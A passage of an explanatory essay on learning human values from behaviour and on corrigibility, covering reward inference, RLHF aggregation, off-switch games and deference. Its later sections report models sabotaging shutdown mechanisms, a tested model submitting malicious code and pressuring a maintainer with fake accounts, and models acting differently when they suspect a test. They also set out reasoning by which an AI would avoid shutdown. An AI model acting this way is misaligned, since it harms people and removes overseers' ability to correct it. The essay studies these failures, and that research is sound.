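The fourth step is a conjecture supported by examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account must specify how strong each bias is. It must also specify what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that between cultures, within them, and even with their own earlier opinions.

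As with Solomonoff's theory, the result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. But the third step seems to hold in any ordinary language. A program that searches for the largest number in a list is as long as one that searches for the smallest. A preference for simplicity therefore gives a person's real values and their opposite about equal weight. No observation of behaviour will change those odds, so a system could predict everything a person does without identifying what the person wants. Measures of simplicity that also count running time have the same problem.

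### What would break the tie?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that recovering values from behaviour requires "normative assumptions", which constrain the planner or the reward and can't be deduced from observation. A weak assumption is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This excludes the anti-rational planner and the planner that ignores rewards, but it doesn't show which of a person's habits are mistakes.

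Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem by itself, because speech is also behaviour and the three absurd accounts cover it too. An anti-rational person who hates dessert would say that they love it, if saying so led to more dessert. Speech can settle which account is right only if we assume that people mostly report their wants truthfully. Even then, people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

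Evidence about what happens inside a person's head is more promising, because accounts that predict the same actions can predict different thoughts. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and stays in the hand. She may want to win money and think her cards are good enough, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, we could look in her code to see which estimate she relied on. But the variables in a program could be mislabelled, and a human brain has no labels at all.

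They compare their result to David Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is". This comparison seems overstated. De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts, and if that is right, inferring what Alice wants from what she does means inferring one fact from another. Scientists always need assumptions to infer a hidden cause from its effects. The argument shows that behaviour and a preference for simplicity are not enough to determine what Alice wants, but it does not show that the question has no answer.

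A system can learn the details of the extra assumptions, but a designer has to supply the decision to trust them. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. A system trained on human writing could learn to predict these judgments very well. But the judgments would then be more behaviour to explain, and nothing in the data requires the system to treat them as correct.

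### How good must the choice model be?

Even with some such assumption, the choice model will be imperfect. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how strongly errors in this model affect the accuracy of the inferred reward.

In the worst case, a tiny error in the model of human behaviour can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a system tries to infer whether they like low numbers or high ones. They like low numbers but greatly overrate a tiny interval next to 1. The interval is so narrow that they almost never pick from it, so a model that leaves out this quirk is nearly perfect. But if the only choice the system sees falls in the interval, it concludes that the person likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues proved that when the options form a continuum, there is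 a quirk like this for any set of observed choices. The quirk can be arbitrarily small and still make the inferred reward wrong by at least half the width of the range of possible rewards. They think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to be exactly where the observed choices happen to fall.

They also found a condition, called strong log-concavity, that limits the error in the inferred reward. Let θ* be the numbers that specify the true reward, θ̃ the system's estimate of them, and D the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts for someone with reward θ*. Under this condition, the expected value of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² is at most 2D/c, where c is a constant that comes from the condition, so halving D halves the bound. Roughly, the condition requires that as the reward for an option rises, the person's probability of choosing it never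 falls and then rises again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates the condition.

In simulations with shortsighted or misinformed people, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as D shrank. The same happened with a model of ten real people who tended to crash a simulated spacecraft while steering it towards a landing pad, because they didn't allow properly for gravity.

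These results are encouraging, but D is hard to measure outside an experiment because calculating it requires already knowing what the person wants. The dessert system with β at 2.2 predicts the customer's choices perfectly, but only by assuming the wrong reward. For a customer who prefers fruit, the same model predicts dessert one day in ten instead of nine, so D is large and the theorem permits a large mistake. Hong and colleagues knew what their participants wanted because they had set the task. They also assumed that the data identify only one reward function, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

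Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to measuring error by the distance between numbers. Values of 0.001 and −0.001 for dessert are very close, but they lead to opposite choices. They instead compare how reward functions rank possible ways of behaving. They work out what could be learned from unlimited data under each of the three standard choice models, and which errors in the model would do no harm. The third model assumes that people seek both reward and variety in their actions.

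| Assumed choice model | What unlimited data reveal | Harmless errors in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | The best behaviour, but usually not how the rest rank | None |
| Boltzmann | The full ranking | A wrong β. If only the best behaviour matters, any error that leaves the best action the most likely |
| Reward plus variety | The full ranking | A wrong weight on variety |

These results hold only if the system uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it. None of the three models is robust to a mistake about how actions lead to outcomes, or about how much less people value later rewards. Suppose a reward function gives a reward of 100 for entering a room and a penalty of 111.1 for leaving it one step later. If each step of delay reduces the value of rewards and penalties to 90 percent, the penalty is worth 100 on entry and cancels the reward. The person's choices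 therefore can't reveal whether their reward function includes these two terms. If a system then plans with that reward function but uses 91 percent, the penalty is worth 101.1 on entry. Entering the room now appears to have a net penalty of 1.1, enough to outweigh a real benefit of 1. With a larger reward and penalty, an even smaller error in the percentage could have the same effect.

Skalse and Abate proved that the resulting error can be as large as their scale allows, however small the difference in discounting. Hong and colleagues found that a mistake about shortsightedness does limited harm, but they assumed that only one reward function fits the behaviour, so the two results are compatible. A preference for simplicity does help here, because a prior that disfavours huge rewards that cancel out would also prevent this failure.

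Another common mistake is to treat people's behaviour as settled while they are still learning. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated a learner navigating a grid, with 25 possible reward functions. After 181 attempts, a system that assumed the learner's behaviour was settled gave the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4 percent. Systems that allowed for learning usually did much better, even if they were wrong about some details of how the learner learned.

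Learning can even make people's preferences easier to infer. Suppose a button produces an apple or a banana at random. If someone has finished learning about the button, we can't tell from their presses which fruit they like. But if someone still learning presses it again only after getting an apple, they probably like apples.

### Learning from comparisons of chatbot answers

A two-option version of the Boltzmann model is widely used to train language models. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes, people typically see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward r to these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). They then train the language model to favour answers with a high reward.

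*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that, within this model, enough comparisons recover the rewards of a fixed set of answers, apart from a constant added to every reward. But the comparisons come from many people with different tastes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that fitting one reward function to everyone's comparisons creates a "mythical" user.

For example, suppose 60 percent of users prefer answer A by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other 40 percent prefer B by 1. B is better on average, because its mean benefit across all users is 0.40 and A's is 0.12. If β is 10, the first group picks A 88 percent of the time and the second almost never does. A therefore wins about 53 percent of comparisons and gets the higher reward, however many comparisons the developers collect. If each user makes only one comparison, the data look the same as data from a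 population in which everyone prefers A by about 0.01.

Gölz and colleagues proved that with one comparison per user, no training method can avoid this problem. For every method, there is a population whose average benefit falls short of the best possible by a factor of roughly β/2. The usual method can do far worse when it has to keep the language model close to its original behaviour. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices can't reveal what kinds of annotators there are, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. No single reward function can fit preferences that form a cycle, and the paper notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because different features decide each comparison.

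In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues question whether these choices express preferences at all. They cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. In 18.6 percent of cases in one of their own tests, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful.

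This large effect shows that the group's apparent values depend heavily on whose answers are included. It doesn't show that the consistent annotators were right. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent, but is answering a different question from someone who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". They also accept that when one answer is clearly better, people's choices probably reflect real preferences.

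### Is there one set of values to find?

A learner can converge to the truth about someone's values only if there is such a truth, and for many questions there clearly is. De Font-Reaulx, for example, is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. People value most things for the sake of something else, such as health, so a system that knows their more basic values can infer many others that they have never shown in their behaviour. De Font-Reaulx argues that this is true even of how people value catastrophes that have never happened. He seems right about such cases, because almost any sensible account of what people want gives the same answer.

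The dessert example stipulated that the customer would rather have fruit. Suppose instead that they sincerely say so every evening and just as sincerely want dessert at every lunch. A system could learn to predict both, but there may be no further fact about which preference is real. Ghafouri and colleagues describe people who work out a preference only when someone asks, and who might choose A over B in three contexts out of four. A learner can converge to that 75 percent, but there may be no further answer to whether the person values A more.

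Values also change, and a system may cause the change. Armstrong and Mindermann consider someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. On one account, the person now wants the product. On another, their wants have not changed and the advertisement has overridden them. Both accounts fit everything the person does before and after seeing the advertisement.

De Font-Reaulx raises a similar problem about someone who values smoking only because they wrongly believe that it is nearly harmless. A system might try to learn what this person wants now, or what they would want if they knew the facts. Each may have a definite answer, but the answers differ, and no amount of data about the smoker can show which one the system should learn.

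## Will an AI that learns human values act on them and accept correction?

An AI that converged to the truth about human values might still not act on them. It could predict people's judgments about right and wrong perfectly and use that knowledge for some other end, just as a swindler may know exactly what a victim wants without caring about it. Some researchers nevertheless think that knowing human values could motivate an AI to act on them, either because training would connect the knowledge to the motive or because the AI would correct its own goals.

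### From a concept to a goal

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described the first possibility in 2020 in *Alignment By Default*. He imagines simulating every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything they do, so it would contain all there is to know about their values, but nobody could point to the part that represents those values. Neural networks can't track every molecule, so they have to use summaries. In many networks, a single neuron or a simple pattern of activity responds to trees. Wentworth expects the same of human values because he thinks they are a natural abstraction, and he gives a 70 percent chance that networks trained to predict will represent them in some similarly simple way.

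Developers then train the network further, using feedback about what people want. The network could score well by using the concept of human values it already has, or by predicting what the people giving the feedback will approve of. Wentworth puts the chance of the first outcome at 10 to 20 percent.

More feedback can make a network more likely to learn the wrong goal. Suppose the network starts out favouring "raters approve what people value" by a million to one over "raters approve what pleases them", because the first rule uses a concept it already has. The rules give different answers in one comparison in fifty, where flattery is involved, and in those cases the raters follow the second rule 90 percent of the time. If training weighs evidence as a Bayesian would, the second rule overtakes the first after about 400 comparisons. If the raters are careless and follow the second rule only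 60 percent of the time, this takes about 8,500. A learner that converges to the truth about the ratings therefore ends up with the wrong goal, because the raters reward flattery.

Wentworth's path therefore needs feedback that is good enough to rule out very different goals but too noisy to reveal the raters' weaknesses, and he says such feedback may not exist. He puts the chance of the whole path working at about 10 percent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term, when the AI would have to align its own successors. He thinks the most likely failure is that developers will keep whichever systems seem to behave well, and so select for systems that only look aligned.

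### Would a nearly aligned AI correct itself?

An AI with a slightly wrong goal might still correct it. In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, Roger Dearnaley says that value learning converges to human values "by deliberate construction" if the AI starts close enough to them. He calls the set of starting points that are close enough a basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a ball ends up at the bottom wherever it is released.

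He lists three requirements:

- The AI must be willing to change its own goals, and must stay willing after each change.
- The changes must aim at what people want, so the AI must already care about that.
- The changes must make progress overall and never produce a version that abandons the process.

Dearnaley thinks that a capable, nearly aligned AI would reason its way to value learning even if nobody had designed it to. The AI would start from the idea that a manufactured thing has the purpose its makers intended. Its makers were fallible, and early AIs are especially likely to have flaws, so its goals probably differ from the intended ones, and it should help to find better ones. It can't use its present goals to decide whether to replace them, because an AI judging by any consistent set of goals will prefer that set to the alternatives. Instead, it has to research what its makers would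 want if they knew more.

The weak step in the argument is the move from purpose to motive. By Dearnaley's definition, the purpose of living things is to pass on their genes, but people who know this still use contraception. Likewise, an AI that did not already care what its makers intended could accept the whole argument without being motivated by it. Dearnaley concedes this in his second requirement. He also thinks that a language model trained only on a great deal of human writing would very likely end up with humanlike self-interest, which would almost certainly put it outside the basin.

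"By construction" is also too strong, because a value learner converges to whatever its method infers from the evidence, which may be wrong. The system that mistook a canteen customer's habit for a preference grew more certain of the wrong answer as it learned, and more diligent self-correction would only have led it to that answer sooner.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, placed the basin of attraction around corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it, rather than around human values. In a passage that *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes, he expects a distorted copy of someone's preferences to persist, because agents generally prefer to build agents that share their own preferences. A corrigible agent would instead want its successors to share its overseer's preferences, even where it has misunderstood them. *The corrigibility basin of attraction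 is a misleading gloss* criticizes this idea but says that it motivates much practical research. Engineers can keep finding and fixing flaws only if the AI doesn't interfere.

### The off-switch game

The best-known attempt to get an AI to accept correction relies on the AI being uncertain about what people want. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a very simple assistance game in *The Off-Switch Game* to study when a robot would let someone switch it off.

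Suppose a gardening robot is deciding whether to cut down an old apple tree. It estimates an 80 percent chance that the owner would welcome the extra light, a benefit of 10 units, and a 20 percent chance that she loves the tree, in which case she would lose 20. If the robot acts at once, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it switches itself off, the benefit is 0. If it announces its plan and waits, the owner will switch it off only if she loves the tree, so the expected benefit is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore does best to wait and leave the owner able to switch it off.

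Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the person always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether its plan is good or bad for her. By waiting, the robot learns from her choice whether the plan is good, and free information can't make a decision worse on average.

The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99.9 percent sure that the owner wants the tree gone, waiting gains only 0.02. If she also makes the wrong choice one time in a hundred, waiting would lose about 0.1 because she would sometimes stop the robot by mistake, and the robot would do better to start cutting. This is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger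 an off switch.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot extremely unsure, because it would then be of little use. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. The trade-off between usefulness and willingness to wait was steeper when the robot had more possible actions.

Later work has added conditions. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved that if people reason imperfectly, a robot will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want. A network that gives only its best estimate doesn't do this. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) showed that if a robot and a person each see only part of the situation, the robot may have reason to disable its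 off switch even when the person is perfectly rational. For instance, the gardening robot might have noticed that the tree is about to fall on the house.

Assistance games are also becoming practical to solve in simple worlds. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable method for solving them. AssistanceZero helped players in the building game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

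### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the owner wants only by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what she wants, and then make its own decision.

The gardening robot could do this by watching the owner. Suppose she makes the wrong choice one time in twenty, but after watching her in the garden for a month, the robot would be wrong about what she wants only one time in a hundred. Letting her decide is worth 7.4 units, while disabling the switch, watching her and then deciding for itself is worth 7.88. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch, even though it starts out exactly as uncertain as before.

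AI safety researchers call the general problem "fully updated deference". It arises for an AI that is uncertain about human values but much more capable than people.

1. The AI considers several accounts of what people value. It believes that people's behaviour is evidence about which account is right, so an attempt to shut it down is informative.
2. The same evidence is available elsewhere, in what people say, do and have written. If the AI keeps running, it expects to learn nearly everything that the attempt could have told it.
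3. Whichever account is true, the AI expects to serve those values better than people would without its help. Continuing to run while it learns therefore looks better than shutting down.
4. Once it has learned all it can, a person reaching for the switch tells it nothing new. It has no more reason to defer than an AI with a fixed goal.
5. The AI can foresee all this, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down even now, while it is still uncertain.

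Designers can't solve this problem by making the AI believe that behaviour reveals little about values, because then pressing the switch would reveal little too. It also doesn't help if no evidence could ever settle some of the AI's uncertainty. A gardening robot whose belief was stuck at 80 percent would learn nothing by waiting, so it would cut down the tree, because it expects a benefit of 4 from doing so.

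The AI's reasoning is sound if it will end up with the right values, and a Bayesian value learner is likely to be certain that it will. By Doob's theorem, if its model implies that the evidence would eventually reveal people's true values, it assigns probability 1 to finding them. The canteen system was certain of this before it had observed any lunches. Designers would most want to switch such a system off if it became sure of the wrong values, but its prior assigns that outcome probability 0.

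When people try to switch the system off, it has to explain their behaviour with the hypotheses it has. Its model of human choice assumes that people often pick the worse of two options, so it can treat their decision as an ordinary mistake. Some coherent learners can doubt that they will converge to the truth, but this would help only if the doubt made the AI trust people's judgment over its own final conclusions.

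### A plus sign in the wrong place

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that one small programming error can be enough to make a value learner ignore a shutdown instruction. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.)

In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. The two cases are equally likely, and the person knows which is true. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the system values the risky action at 2 or 54. A system with this error prefers the risky action in either case. It can learn from the person's instructions which case it is in, but not that 54 should have been −50.

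The error and the bad case occur together 5 percent of the time, which reduces the game's expected value by 2.5 units. The most anyone can gain from the game is 2 units, so its expected value is negative whatever the person does. Adding an instruction to shut down doesn't change this, because the faulty system estimates that obeying would lose 2 or 54 units.

The theorem about the off-switch game doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the system's beliefs about the person's preferences are correct. Carey tried several repairs:

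- **Forced shutdown.** If separate code makes the system stop on command, the person can ask for the safe action and stop the system if it starts on the risky one. This is worth 0.9 on average. But if the system can reach the same result by a route on which the command isn't available, it will take that route.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** A faulty system then obeys, but a sound one shuts down as well, so nobody gains anything.
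- **A reward that exactly compensates for shutting down.** The system no longer minds being stopped, but if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit, it will avoid it.

Testing the system's predictions first might not expose the fault. Carey describes a system that can't tell a good action from a bad one, gives both the same label, and always performs the bad one. Its predictions are perfect while it watches a person repeatedly choose the good action. If the good action is shutting down, the system will pass the test and then never shut down when told to.

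Carey concludes that an AI needs a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. This seems right, because people need an off switch mainly when the designers have made a mistake, and a guarantee that holds only if they made none doesn't help then.

### Is deference needed at all?

Defenders of assistance games reply that if an AI's prior includes the true values and the AI learns them, it refuses to stop only when people would want it to if they knew what it knows. If it learns the wrong values, they argue, the fault lies in its prior or its model of people, which the designers should fix. They add that people plainly want to be able to switch AI systems off, so a system that learned their values even moderately well would take this into account.

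Christiano accepts that the problem comes down to reaching the right values in the limit, but he thinks the hard part is specifying a procedure that does so. Many researchers became interested in corrigibility because they hoped it would spare them this task. They expect any model of human values we can write down to be somewhat wrong, and they want people to be able to correct the results. Uncertainty about values doesn't give them that if the AI will defer only when its model is right.

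Stuart Russell helped devise the off-switch game. As Christiano understands him, Russell hopes that cognitive science can keep improving our models of people as AI advances, so that the current best model is always good enough. Christiano finds this plausible for a short period, or if AI does much of the science. He also finds it plausible that an AI could gain a good enough understanding of people's wish to correct it, even if it never learned all their values.

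Christiano's answer is convincing. Since different values can fit the same behaviour perfectly, more data won't by itself lead an AI to the right ones. The reply about people wanting an off switch is better, because that preference is much easier to learn than the rest of what people value. But the AI must also give that preference enough weight. An AI that treats people's wish for control as one benefit among many may decide that some other benefit outweighs it.

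Some designs avoid this weighing by giving shutdown absolute priority. Benavoli and colleagues propose that if a person says "shut down", no benefit from the task should justify continuing. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly ranks an AI's aims, with the ordinary task last. It also proves that an AI can obey every correction and still do harm overall, or resist correction and still do good overall.

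*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes another proposal, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, for an agent that has no preference between running for longer and running for less time. Neither approach requires the AI to be uncertain about its goals. Both are more promising than uncertainty alone because designers have to specify much less. But Carey's example of the alternative route shows that a rule about obeying the switch also has to prevent the AI from avoiding the switch.

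### What trained models prefer

Today's language models don't keep an explicit probability distribution over human values, so these arguments apply to them only loosely. But researchers can test whether the models' preferences are converging and, if so, on what.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They used each model's choices to fit a score for each outcome. More capable models made more consistent choices. The largest models had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, less than 1 percent of the time. More capable models also had more similar scores, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping data.

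The models often agree on values that most people wouldn't endorse. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, made choices that implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's. The models' political preferences were also similar to one another, consistent with earlier reports that their answers lean left. Some trends were more reassuring. For example, most of the larger models were averse to gaining power by force. Like agreement between two coin learners who share a false assumption, the models' agreement doesn't show that they are right.

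Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to such changes, especially where the original preference was strong. This is the opposite of the willingness to change that Dearnaley requires. But as Mazeika and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the models would actively resist retraining.

The models could answer only "A" or "B", and such answers may not predict what a model does. In open-ended questions, though, the largest models chose the option with their highest score more than 60 percent of the time. Further training a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly also changed its preferences, reducing its political bias, including in situations the training hadn't covered.

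### What trained models do

Behavioural experiments test more directly whether models accept correction. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish the tasks. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence.

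A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with the usual safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of the 43 test runs.

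Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used simulations to investigate the incident for the institute. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm real people. It attacked in 3 of 25 runs even when its own notes on the task included an explicit instruction not to. Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked despite saying, when asked, that this would do harm.

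This resembles the gap between knowing what people value and acting on it. The models could give the right answer, so ignorance of human values doesn't explain the attacks, but they may not have used that knowledge while they worked. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm. Mythos 5 also often concluded, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over better to answering direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, although they couldn't test this without details of the training.

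The size of the gap depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was a real person, the gap was clear in just three models. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did much better and produced no attacks to analyse. This may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test, and models that suspect one generally don't attack.
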